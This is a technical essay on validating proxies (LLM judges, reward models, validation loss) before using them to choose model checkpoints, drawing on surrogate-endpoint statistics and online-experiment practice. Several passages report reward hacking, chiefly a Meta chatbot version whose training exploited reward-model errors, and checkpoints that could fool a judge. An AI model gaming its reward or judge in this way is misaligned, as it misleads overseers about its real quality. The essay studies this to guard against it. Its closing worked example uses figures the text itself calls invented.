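Suppose network A has a training loss of 0.10 and a generalization gap of 0.30, while network B has a training loss of 0.30 and a gap of 0.20. A is the better model because its test loss is 0.40, compared with 0.50 for B. But choosing the network with the smaller gap would select B, even if the gap were measured perfectly.

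The table shows how well validation loss ranked the networks, how the proxy correlated with the gap (after controlling for learning rate and network size), and what happened when Nagarsekar and colleagues chose networks by the sum of their ranks on both measures. It excludes networks in which more than half the hidden units had stopped working.

| Task | Validation loss and loss in use (ρ) | Proxy and gap (ρ) | Effect of adding the proxy to validation loss |
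|---|---|---|---|
| Five molecular tasks | 0.44 to 0.77 | 0.16 to 0.35 | significant gain on one |
| Amylase (a protein) | 0.01 | 0.56 | no significant change |
| Hydrophobic Core (proteins) | −0.10 | −0.30 | significant harm |
| Drug response | 0.19 | 0.01 | no significant change |

The researchers had expected the proxy to help most where validation failed. Validation failed on Hydrophobic Core because every protein variant in the final test was fitter than any in the training data. Validation loss recovered only about 9% of the possible gain over a random pick, compared with about 80% on a molecular task with a milder shift. Adding the proxy on Hydrophobic Core made the choice worse than a random pick.

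#### A win from networks that had stopped working

On the Amylase task, before the researchers excluded any networks, the proxy typically chose a network in which 99.8% of the hidden units gave zero for every training example checked. That network predicted practically the same value for every protein, so it was useless for deciding which proteins to make. Yet the proxy's choice had a lower error than validation's choice in all 20 repetitions, with a median improvement of 1.39 on an error of about 2.5.

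A dead unit always outputs zero, and the proxy rewards low activation. The low error was real, because the training and test data differed so much that predicting the training average beat almost every working network. After removing networks with mostly dead units, the improvement shrank to 0.36 and was no longer significant. When only networks with exactly constant predictions were removed, the proxy still chose networks with 96% of their units dead.

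They devised this exclusion rule after seeing the result, so it is better evidence of what went wrong than of how the proxy would do in a fresh test. A judge that rarely penalizes safe answers could make a similar mistake with a checkpoint that gives the same safe answer to every prompt.

#### Where the proxy helped

On one version of a task about how readily molecules dissolve in fat, adding the proxy gave a better choice than validation alone in 10 repetitions, the same choice in 9 and a worse one in 1, a consistent but tiny improvement. On another version of that task, the researchers let the proxy guide which settings the search tried next, and the rank correlation between predictions and measurements rose from 0.688 to 0.705. A second search method gave a similar gain. On Hydrophobic Core, letting the proxy guide the search made no difference with one search method and lowered the correlation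 from 0.311 to 0.273 with the other.

They also tried to make validation fail in the drug-response task by moving the examples that all networks found hard into the final test. Instead, the rank correlation between validation loss and loss in use rose from 0.19 to 0.83 and 0.71 in two repetitions. The hard examples lowered every network's score by a similar amount, so the order barely changed. A final test that is much harder than the validation set is therefore not in itself a reason to distrust a choice based on validation loss.

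The candidates were small networks, each with its own settings, rather than checkpoints of a language model, and the proxy was not a judge. The results are still useful evidence about selection because the researchers knew every candidate's final loss and could see what each rule had missed.

### Choosing checkpoints by the hardest questions

Some signals do seem to help within a single run. *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* tests one on small models trained with a reward for correct answers to mathematics problems. The researchers trained three models of up to about 1 billion parameters on each of three data sets, with three random seeds each. Every run lasted 1,000 steps and produced ten checkpoints.

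To score a checkpoint, they look back at the questions from the previous 100 training steps and keep those on which the model was least certain. The uncertainty of an answer with T tokens is

u = −(1/T) · Σ log p(token)

where p is the probability the model gave to each token it wrote. They average u over the eight answers to each question, keep the most uncertain few percent of questions and average the rewards on them. The checkpoint with the highest average wins. Training already records everything this needs, so the extra cost is negligible.

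The idea is that questions nearly every checkpoint answers correctly cannot separate the checkpoints. But using few questions makes the score noisier, and keeping 3% of the 800 questions in a 100-step window leaves 24. Each checkpoint is also scored on different questions, so differences in question difficulty don't cancel out as they would if all checkpoints answered the same ones.

The selected checkpoints were evaluated on four mathematics tests. With three models, this made 12 combinations of model and test for each training data set. The method was best or tied for best in 6 of the 12 for one data set, 9 for another and 5 for the third. The table shows the average accuracy (%) over all nine combinations of model and training data, calculated from the published results.

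| Selection rule | MATH-500 | Minerva | OlympiadBench | AMC 2023 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward on the most uncertain questions | 39.1 | 6.7 | 10.5 | 23.1 | 19.9 |
| Last checkpoint | 37.6 | 6.7 | 10.1 | 20.4 | 18.7 |
| Reward on a validation set | 38.2 | 6.3 | 9.6 | 19.8 | 18.5 |
| Reward on all recent training questions | 38.3 | 5.8 | 10.0 | 19.6 | 18.4 |

The method gained about 1.2 points over keeping the last checkpoint, but nearly all of this came from two tests. One is AMC 2023, which has only a few dozen problems, so results vary widely between seeds. The other is MATH-500, which the researchers also used to decide what percentage of questions to keep, so its result is probably too favorable. The gain on the remaining two tests averaged only about 0.2 points.

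Choosing by validation reward did slightly worse than keeping the last checkpoint. With so few runs, this could be chance, but it shows that the usual rule is not a safe default. The paper doesn't report the accuracy of the best checkpoint in each run, so readers can't calculate how much of the possible gain any of these rules recovered.

The reward here was an automatic check of the answer. If it had come from a judge instead, the judge might have made the most mistakes on the hardest questions, and the method could have favored checkpoints that fooled the judge.

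#### Validation loss tends to stop too early

In several fine-tuning projects, validation loss was lowest well before other measures peaked. In one of Zhang and Fan's runs, loss was lowest after the first of three passes through the data, while text overlap kept rising until the end. *Instruct-SkillMix* (2024) reports a 15-pass run of Mistral 7B in which loss was lowest after pass 2. The researchers instead chose pass 11, which had the highest win rate on held-out prompts, as scored by a judge. The advantage held on AlpacaEval, but that benchmark also relies on a judge, which may have preferred the later checkpoint's style.

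*AdaTutor* (2026) has firmer evidence because its score depends on correct answers. The model tutors a student on school mathematics problems. The researchers ran complete five-turn tutoring sessions with each checkpoint and measured accuracy at the end. The best checkpoint, from step 220, reached 91.9%, while the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, from step 120, reached 88.6%. The researchers chose the best checkpoint by this same score, so its lead is probably somewhat too large. But the result suggests that testing a model on the task it will perform can be worth the extra computation.

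### Human ratings of closely related versions

Very few published studies seem to have collected human ratings for a series of checkpoints from one run. One obvious reason is the number of ratings needed. *Dynamics of Instruction Fine-Tuning for Chinese Large Language Models* (2023) had hundreds of checkpoints to evaluate, 15 for each setting, and used a partly automated procedure to save human annotators work. The translation data of Kocmi and colleagues come closer, but they cover successive systems rather than checkpoints of one run.

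Human votes are also noisy. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes submitting two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B to Chatbot Arena without revealing that they were the same. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. The confidence intervals extended about 20 points on each side, so a 17-point gap is unremarkable. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, a gap of roughly two standard errors. Picking the higher scorer would have gained nothing in the first case and probably something in the second, but the votes alone would not have clearly distinguished the two cases.

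#### Nine versions of one model

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports the most direct human comparison of sibling models. The team trained nine versions of Llama 3.1 8B that differed only in which reward model had picked the preferred answers in the training data. Visitors to Chatbot Arena then compared these versions with each other and with three unmodified Llama models, casting 12,190 votes. The nine versions scored between 1,172 and 1,216, and the best would beat the worst in about 56% of votes. Even with about 2,000 comparisons per model, the confidence intervals extended about 10 points either way, so the intervals of many neighbors in the ranking overlapped.

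Frick and colleagues studied which tests of a reward model predict the quality of the model it helps to train. One test, the usual kind of validation, compared each reward model's ranking of 20 well-known models with people's ranking. Its results had almost no correlation with human scores for the trained models. The best predictor was how often a reward model agreed with people on individual pairs of answers, and their benchmark's correlation with the human scores reached 0.77. Scores on RewardBench, an earlier benchmark, correlated negatively with the human scores.

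This is close to direct evidence that a proxy's ability to rank different models is a poor guide to its usefulness within one search. But with only nine versions, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 0.95, and a correlation of zero has one from about −0.66 to 0.66, so the two tests may not differ as much as they appear to. The researchers also tried many measures on many kinds of prompts, which makes it more likely that the best results were partly luck. And they used the reward models to shape the training data for the nine versions, not to choose among them afterwards.

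#### Successive versions of a chatbot

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a Meta chatbot that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Before the public launch, human annotators compared new versions with their predecessors and preferred the new one 50.2% to 52.5% of the time. The reward model rated the new one better 53.6% to 57.6% of the time. Its ratings matched the annotators' overall preference for the new versions, at least for versions the team had already selected, but overstated the improvement.

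After the launch, the team tested each new version on a random group of users for a week, and seven of eight increased engagement. The exception was version 12, which had the highest win rate, 70.7%, as measured by a reward model trained on conversations with users. Engagement among active users fell by 2.9%, and the share of users who were active hardly changed. Nie and colleagues conclude that training had exploited errors in the reward model. Engagement is also only a proxy for quality, since people may spend more time with a chatbot for reasons that have little to do with how good its answers are.

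The reward models also needed frequent updates. A model trained on data up to November 2024 matched annotators' preferences on 54.6% of pairs from live chats in the next batch, barely above chance. After training on that batch as well, it reached 66.9%. The batches may have differed in their conversations as well as in the chatbot's answers, but either way, testing the reward model on old data would have missed the drop.

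The offline scores contained a warning about version 12, whose win rate rose to 70.7% on user conversations but fell to 43.7% on internal ones. The team now treats a large disagreement between the two as a sign of trouble and tries to keep win rates below 65%. The next three versions stayed within that limit and increased engagement again. Because the limit is based on a single failure, it may not suit other projects.

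## How to validate a proxy before selecting with it

Medical researchers faced this problem long before machine learning researchers did. Waiting to see how long patients live can take years, so they often measure something that changes sooner, such as blood pressure or tumor growth, and call it a surrogate endpoint. Many surrogates predict well which patients are in danger but may not reliably predict which treatment is better.

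The number of extra heartbeats is a well-known example of a proxy that failed as a guide to choosing a treatment. After a heart attack, patients with frequent extra beats are more likely to die suddenly, and two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppress those beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial gave 1,498 such patients one of the drugs or a placebo. After an average of 10 months, 63 of the 755 patients on a drug had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%), according to Journal Watch (1991). A doctor who chose between drug and placebo by counting extra heartbeats would have chosen the drug, which had the higher death rate.

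### Predicting patients and predicting treatments

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed conditions under which a surrogate can replace the true outcome in a test of whether a treatment works. Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000) restate them in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*:

- The treatment changes the surrogate.
- The treatment changes the true outcome.
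- The surrogate predicts the true outcome.
- Among patients with the same surrogate value, the treatment makes no further difference to the outcome.

The last condition is P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S), where T is the true outcome, S is the surrogate and Z is the treatment. The heart drugs violated it because patients taking them died more often than expected from their heartbeats.

The conditions are hard to apply. Once a trial has shown that the treatment changes the true outcome, nobody needs the surrogate any more. And no test can prove that the treatment makes no further difference, because a trial may be too small to detect one. Buyse and colleagues used data from two large trials of ovarian cancer treatments, with the time until the cancer progressed as a surrogate for survival. The two had a correlation of 0.94 among patients on the same treatment. But the treatment's effect on survival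 was not statistically significant (p = 0.079), so strictly the surrogate failed the conditions. A 2024 reporting checklist, *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, calls Prentice's criteria conceptually important but of limited use in practice.

Buyse and colleagues therefore replaced the pass-or-fail tests with two measures of the strength of association. Let αᵢ be the treatment's effect on the surrogate in trial i, and βᵢ its effect on the true outcome. The patient-level association is the correlation between surrogate and outcome among patients in the same trial, after allowing for treatment. The trial-level association is how well αᵢ predicts βᵢ across trials. Only the trial-level association shows whether a treatment with a larger effect on the surrogate also tends to have a larger effect on the outcome. NICE, which assesses treatments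 for public funding in the UK, says in its guidance that patient-level association alone is not enough (quoted in Weir and Taylor, 2022, *Informed decision‐making*).

Estimating a trial-level association requires many trials. Buyse and colleagues had only four for ovarian cancer, so they treated each hospital in the two largest trials as a separate small trial, which gave them 50 units. With enough units, researchers can also calculate the surrogate threshold effect, which *Statistical validation of surrogate outcome measures* (Buyse, 2011) defines as the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts a statistically significant effect on the true outcome.

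When the proxy is a judge that scores answers, each answer corresponds to a patient in a clinical trial, and each change in training corresponds to a treatment. Patient-level validation tests whether people prefer the answers that the judge scores highly. Trial-level validation tests whether human ratings also rise when the average judge score rises from one version to the next. Choosing a checkpoint requires trial-level validation, but most published validations compare single answers or unrelated models.

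### Proxies in online experiments

Internet companies test a change by showing it to a random group of users and comparing them with the rest. When the outcome they care about takes months to arrive, they use a faster proxy. Darmon, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *proxymate*, describe how Meta checks such proxies at four levels:

| Level | Question |
|---|---|
| Representativity | Do the labeled cases resemble the population of interest? |
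| Unit | Does the proxy track the true outcome for individuals? |
| Estimate | Does it lead to the same conclusion within one experiment? |
| Domain | Does the relation hold from one experiment to the next? |

A proxy can predict individual outcomes poorly and still be good for decisions, the reverse of the heartbeat count. In one case at Meta, the true outcome was revenue after unpaid bills, which takes more than 60 days to settle, so the proxy was a machine learning model's immediate prediction of it. The predictions for individual customers were too noisy to pass most of the unit-level checks. But across 27 comparisons from 22 past experiments, the effect on the proxy explained 82% of the variance in the effect on the true outcome, and the two effects had the same sign in 23 comparisons. Darmon and colleagues altered the published figures slightly to protect confidential data. Meta now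 uses the proxy to decide whether a change helps or hurts, and waits for the true outcome when it needs to know the size of the effect.

The other case was an estimate of how many accounts on a messaging platform were scams. Experts had labeled about 42,000 accounts from a review queue full of accounts that someone had already flagged, and found scams in 31.9% of them. After reweighting to match the whole platform, the estimate was 3.0%, which was uncertain because a few accounts received most of the weight. One of the three candidate proxies had agreed strongly with the experts before reweighting. Afterwards, the three caught only 17% to 32% of scams, and Meta rejected them all. A team would create the same problem by asking people to label only the prompts where a judge's output looked suspicious.

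People can also generalize a failed validation too far, since a judge that fails on one kind of training run may still be useful on another. In medicine, *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, argues that doctors extended the heart trial's warning to kinds of heart disease it had not studied.

#### Errors shared by the proxy and the outcome

Companies usually measure the proxy and the true outcome on the same customers. If a group happens to include unusually keen shoppers, both go up, and the two seem to agree about an effect that doesn't exist. Provenzano (2026), in *The Noise Is the Signal*, studied this in 262 past experiments at the online retailer Zalando, with 69 candidate proxies. The observed covariance between the two measured effects is a sum:

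observed covariance = covariance of true effects + covariance of sampling errors

Provenzano split the customers at random to remove the shared error from an evaluation, making each decision on one half and measuring its payoff on the other. The average payoff from one way of choosing a proxy was 0.249 with this split, but appeared to be 0.562 when both steps used the same customers.

Human labels for checkpoints can also reflect luck. If people and the judge rate the same answers, a checkpoint whose answers happened to be unusually good gets high marks from both, and their agreement reflects luck that will not recur. Taking the judge's scores from one set of prompts and the human labels from another avoids this.

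Some companies instead estimate the shared error and subtract it, but Provenzano found that this can make it harder to choose the best proxy. Suppose proxy A has a true covariance of 1.0 with the outcome and a shared error of 1.0, while proxy B has 0.8 and 0.4. The observed covariances are 2.0 and 1.2, a gap of 0.8. Subtracting the exact shared error reduces the gap to 0.2, but the random error from having few experiments stays the same. Ranking the proxies as reliably as before the subtraction would therefore take 16 times as many experiments.

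In simulations based on Zalando's data, the uncorrected method ordered 82% of pairs of proxies correctly, compared with 64% and 73% for two methods that removed all the shared error. The uncorrected method did better because proxies with more shared error also tended to be better proxies. When Provenzano set the shared error to zero in the simulation, the uncorrected method fell to 60%, below all but one of the corrections. The result comes from one retailer, so a team shouldn't assume that its own shared errors are informative. Splitting the data is safer because it doesn't depend on that assumption.

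### A procedure for checkpoints

The same ideas lead to a procedure for testing a judge, or any other proxy, before using it to choose among versions.

1. State the decision. Write down which candidates the team will choose among, what quality it wants and what it will do if the proxy fails. Also fix the smallest improvement that would justify a different choice, before anyone has seen the results.
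2. Gather candidates from earlier runs of the same kind, with similar data, rewards and model size. Include every checkpoint the team would seriously consider, and leave out broken ones. Darmon and colleagues treat conclusions from fewer than five past experiments as unreliable, and five runs seems a sensible minimum as well.
3. Label close pairs blind. Show people two answers to the same prompt in random order, without naming the checkpoints or revealing the judge's verdict. Draw the prompts at random from the intended use, and have a second person rate some of the pairs.
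4. Run the proxy on different prompts, exactly as it will run in the real search, with the same judge version, instructions and number of prompts.
5. Calculate the correlation, tie rate, recovery and regret separately for each run, then average them. Pooling the runs would mix in differences between them, which are irrelevant to a choice within one run.
6. Compare the proxy's choice with a random pick and with the last checkpoint.
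7. When the proxy passes and picks a winner in a new run, confirm that winner against the default on fresh prompts, using a measure that played no part in the choice.

The decision in step 1 is easy to get wrong. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examines the practice of training small models on several data sets to choose one for a large model. Slightly raising the small models' learning rate reversed the order of two versions of one data set. Whoever trains the large model will tune its learning rate to the chosen data, so the target should be each data set's quality after tuning. With that target, the researchers tested whether training the small models at a far lower learning rate than usual would help. Across a single pool of 23 data sets, the small models' ranking then had a correlation above 0.95 with that of larger, tuned models.

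Regret is the quality lost by not choosing the best candidate:

regret = quality of the best candidate − quality of the chosen one

Regret is measured in points, while recovery is a share of the possible gain, so a proxy can do well on one and poorly on the other. If the best checkpoint is only half a point better than average, a recovery of zero means a regret of half a point, which may not matter. If the best is 10 points better than average, a recovery of 70% still leaves a regret of 3 points.

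The tie rate helps diagnose a weak result. If the judge gives most answers tied scores but usually orders the others correctly, having it compare answers in pairs may help. If it often orders the others incorrectly, the team needs a different judge.

The labels also allow a rough test of Prentice's last condition, using pairs of answers from two checkpoints that the judge scored equally. If the judge is only noisy, people will tend to prefer the answers from the checkpoint it ranks higher overall. If they consistently prefer those from the lower-ranked one, the judge is probably overrating something that changed during training.

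### Twelve checkpoints and 3,000 labels

Suppose a team has a finished run with 12 checkpoints and can collect 3,000 human comparisons. It decides to replace the last checkpoint only if another beats it at least 55% of the time, counting ties as half a win. If a fifth of comparisons are ties, 624 comparisons give about an 80% chance of detecting a 55% win rate. The team sets those aside to confirm a future winner, which leaves 2,376 for validating the proxy.

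Twelve checkpoints make 66 pairs, so each pair gets 36 comparisons, on different prompts for each pair. The team could instead compare every other checkpoint only with the last one. That would measure each checkpoint's lead over the last one just as precisely, but the gaps between the other checkpoints less precisely.

The invented results below show each checkpoint's estimated win rate against the average checkpoint of the run. The judge's scores come from 1,000 other prompts.

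| Checkpoint | Human win rate (%) | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44 | 71.8 |
| 2 | 46 | 72.4 |
| 3 | 48 | 72.1 |
| 4 | 49 | 73.1 |
| 5 | 51 | 72.5 |
| 6 | 50 | 72.8 |
| 7 | 53 | 73.2 |
| 8 | 52 | 72.6 |
| 9 | 55 | 73.4 |
| 10 | 51 | 74.3 |
| 11 | 49 | 73.7 |
| 12 | 52 | 74.1 |

The correlation is 0.59, which looks encouraging. The choices look less so:

| Choice | Human win rate (%) | Recovery | Regret (points) |
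|---|---|---|---|
| Random pick (average) | 50 | 0% | 5 |
| Judge's favorite (10) | 51 | 20% | 4 |
| Last checkpoint (12) | 52 | 40% | 3 |
| People's favorite (9) | 55 | 100% | 0 |

The judge did slightly better than chance and slightly worse than keeping the last checkpoint. Nearly all of its correlation comes from the first three checkpoints, which both the judge and the people rated lowest. Without them, the correlation is 0.04. If the team would never have shipped those three, they don't belong in the test. Among the other nine, a checkpoint that scores one point higher with the judge has a human win rate only 0.1 points higher on average, so no lead the judge's scores are likely to show would justify choosing one checkpoint over another.

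The human win rates are uncertain too. The difference between any two has a standard error of about 3 points, and label noise accounts for about half of the variance in win rates across checkpoints, so even a perfect judge would have a correlation of only about 0.71 with these labels. Checkpoint 9 was people's favorite, and the highest of several noisy win rates tends to be an overestimate (the winner's curse). Shrinking the win rates to account for noise reduces checkpoint 9's estimated lead over the judge's favorite from 4 points to about 2.

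A single run isn't enough to validate a proxy. With 12 independent candidates, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.59 runs from 0.03 to 0.87. Five runs with the same average correlation would narrow the interval to between 0.37 and 0.75, but would require 11,880 labels. Neighboring checkpoints are not independent, so the true intervals are wider.

The team has no evidence yet that selecting with the judge works better than its default of keeping the last checkpoint. For the next run, it would be sensible to keep the last checkpoint and use the judge only to detect a collapse. If the team still wants to try the checkpoint the judge scores highest, it can use the 624 reserved labels to compare that checkpoint with the last one on new prompts.

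### Which people supply the labels

The procedure treats human labels as the truth, but different groups of people can label the same items very differently. SummEval, a collection of 1,600 automatic summaries of news articles, has separate ratings from three experts and five crowdworkers. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one judge's scores with both sets of ratings. Depending on the aspect of quality rated, the scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' ratings and at 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers'. The experts' ratings predicted the crowdworkers' no better than the judge's scores did.

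The usual check on labels would have missed this, because it measures whether raters in the same group agree with one another, and both groups did. A single crowdworker's ratings correlated at 0.61 to 0.63 with the average of the other four. But the crowdworkers' ratings depended mostly on which article was being summarized. The choice of system, out of 16, explained about 1% of the variance in their ratings, no more than chance would produce. It explained 18% to 34% of the variance in the experts' ratings.

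The crowdworkers' ratings were therefore useless for choosing a system, however consistent they were. This doesn't prove that the experts were right. Unlike the crowdworkers, the experts rated everything twice and saw each other's first scores before the second round, which may have made their scores more alike.

Unreliable raters are harder to detect when they compare checkpoints, because even reliable raters may fail to tell apart checkpoints that are equally good. A team can test the raters by including one clearly worse version, but should leave that version out when calculating correlation and recovery. If a product has several kinds of users, the team also has to decide whose preferences count before collecting any labels.

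### Tuning or replacing the judge

Rewriting the judge's instructions until it agrees with the human labels is also a search, so the final agreement rate is subject to the winner's curse. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, reports tuning a judge of code quality on 15 directories until its score exactly matched the reference score on 80% of them. On the full set of 54 directories, it matched on 51.9%. If the full set includes the original 15, the judge matched 16 of the other 39, or 41%.

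Some of the drop may come from the labels. Engineers scored the first 15 directories, but a language model adjusted to match them scored the other 39. The six sets of instructions that Wahi tried on the full set matched between 23 and 28 directories. With so few labels, the set with the most matches may not be the best. A team that tunes its judge should keep some runs out of the tuning and measure recovery only on those.

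A new version of the judge also needs a new validation. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three open models score the same machine learning research proposals. They then looked at which proposals made the top 30%:

| Update | Change in the top 30% | Pairs tied after the update |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 37% | 18% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 39% | 26% |
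| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 59% | 86% |

The new Mistral model gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote specific comments about each one, so someone reading the comments would not have noticed the problem. On code reviews, the same model could tell good work from bad.

Zhang and Yang distinguish three ways a judge's scores can change when a new version replaces the old one. If all the scores have shifted but their order is the same, the team can convert old scores to the new scale. If the order has changed, the team has to score everything again with the new version. If the scores have bunched together, the team should not use the new version for that task. Zhang and Yang suggest checking for all three with about 200 judge calls on a fixed set of examples. This check can show that the judge has changed, but the team needs human labels to tell whether it has become better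 at choosing checkpoints.

Newer or larger judges are not reliably better. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) made 18 comparisons between neighboring sizes or releases of a judge. Only two showed a clear gain in accuracy, both from replacing a very small model (1.7 billion parameters) with one of 4 billion. Within a single search, it is safest to choose one judge version at the start and score every checkpoint with it.

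### Correcting the judge with human labels

Instead of rewriting the judge's instructions, a team can estimate its error and subtract it. Suppose a judge accepts 72% of a checkpoint's answers to 1,000 prompts. People label 100 other answers from the same checkpoint and accept 62% of them, while the judge accepts 70%. The judge seems to be 8 points too generous, so the corrected figure is 72 − 8 = 64%. In general,

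corrected score = judge's average on the unlabeled answers + average of (label − judge's score) on the labeled ones

Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. It gives the right answer on average if the labeled answers are a random sample. Each checkpoint needs its own labels, because subtracting the same 8 points from every checkpoint's score would not change their order.

How much the judge helps depends on its correlation ρ with the labels for the checkpoint's answers. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, proved that for right-or-wrong scores, no unbiased correction that uses only these scores and labels can be worth more than multiplying the number of labels by

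1 / (1 − ρ²)

Even with unlimited judge scores added, 100 labels are equivalent to at most 133 labels alone when ρ = 0.5, and at most 526 when ρ = 0.9.

They also proved that ρ² is at most 0.5 when the judge's scores match the truth at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated model is right. The judge can then at most double the value of the labels. High agreement may therefore be of little use. For example, if a model answers 90% of questions correctly, a judge that accepts every answer agrees with the truth 90% of the time, but its scores contain no information about which answers are wrong.

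High agreement doesn't guarantee the right order either. If a judge agrees with the truth on 95% of each model's answers, its score could be 5 points too high for one model and 5 points too low for another, so the order is certain only when the true gap exceeds 10 points. The judge's errors on two checkpoints are usually more alike than in this worst case. But Dorner and colleagues also show how a better model can systematically score lower. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and every candidate correctly answers all the questions the judge does, plus some that the judge gets wrong. Better candidates then contradict the judge more often and score lower, so the judge's ranking is reversed. This could happen with checkpoints that become better than their judge during training.

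In tests on MMLU's multiple-choice questions and on MT-Bench, adding the judge's right-or-wrong scores helped less than doubling the number of labels in almost every case. The exception was a strong judge evaluating Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. Dorner and colleagues add that a judge can reduce the number of labels needed by more when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. A team that trains small models and judges them with a large one may therefore do better than the limit suggests.

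A judge usually helps less when choosing between checkpoints. The gain then depends on how strongly the judge's preferences between two answers to the same prompt correlate with people's. This correlation was 0.27 in Landesberg's main best-of-n study. At that level the formula gives a factor of 1.08, so 100 labels combined with the judge would be about as informative as 108 labels alone.

Correcting a proxy can make the choice worse. Darmon and colleagues prove that correcting an already accurate proxy increases its error, because the correction adds the labels' random error. If a judge disagrees with people on 16% of answers, a correction based on 100 labels has a standard error of about 4 points for each checkpoint. Labeling the same prompts for every checkpoint cancels some of this error, but when the checkpoints are a point apart, the team might still do better to accept a small bias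 than to correct it.

### When validation costs more than it can gain

A team can estimate the largest possible benefit before buying more labels. In the example, the checkpoints' true win rates have an estimated standard deviation of 2.2 points after removing label noise. The best of 12 independent candidates with that spread would be about 3.5 points better than average. Selecting with a judge whose true within-pool correlation is 0.5 would gain half of that, about 1.8 points. The last checkpoint is probably about 1 point better than average, so using the judge would add less than a point over choosing the last checkpoint by default.

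The team had decided to ignore any version less than 5 points better than the last checkpoint. Even a perfect judge would rarely find a version that much better in such a pool, so buying more labels to validate this judge would be a waste. It would probably be better to change the data or the reward, which can produce versions that differ more.

If the spread is larger but the team has only one run to choose from, it should label that run's own checkpoints. With the 2,376 labels in the example, the team would choose with a correlation of about 0.71 and recover roughly 71% of the possible gain. Labeling an old run's checkpoints instead would only show whether a judge might be good enough for the new run.

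Validation is worthwhile when the team will make the same kind of choice many times, and it need not be a separate expense. In each of its next five runs, the team can have people label the candidates, use those labels to choose, and record what the judge would have chosen. It can then use the labels and the judge's choices to decide whether the judge can make the sixth choice.
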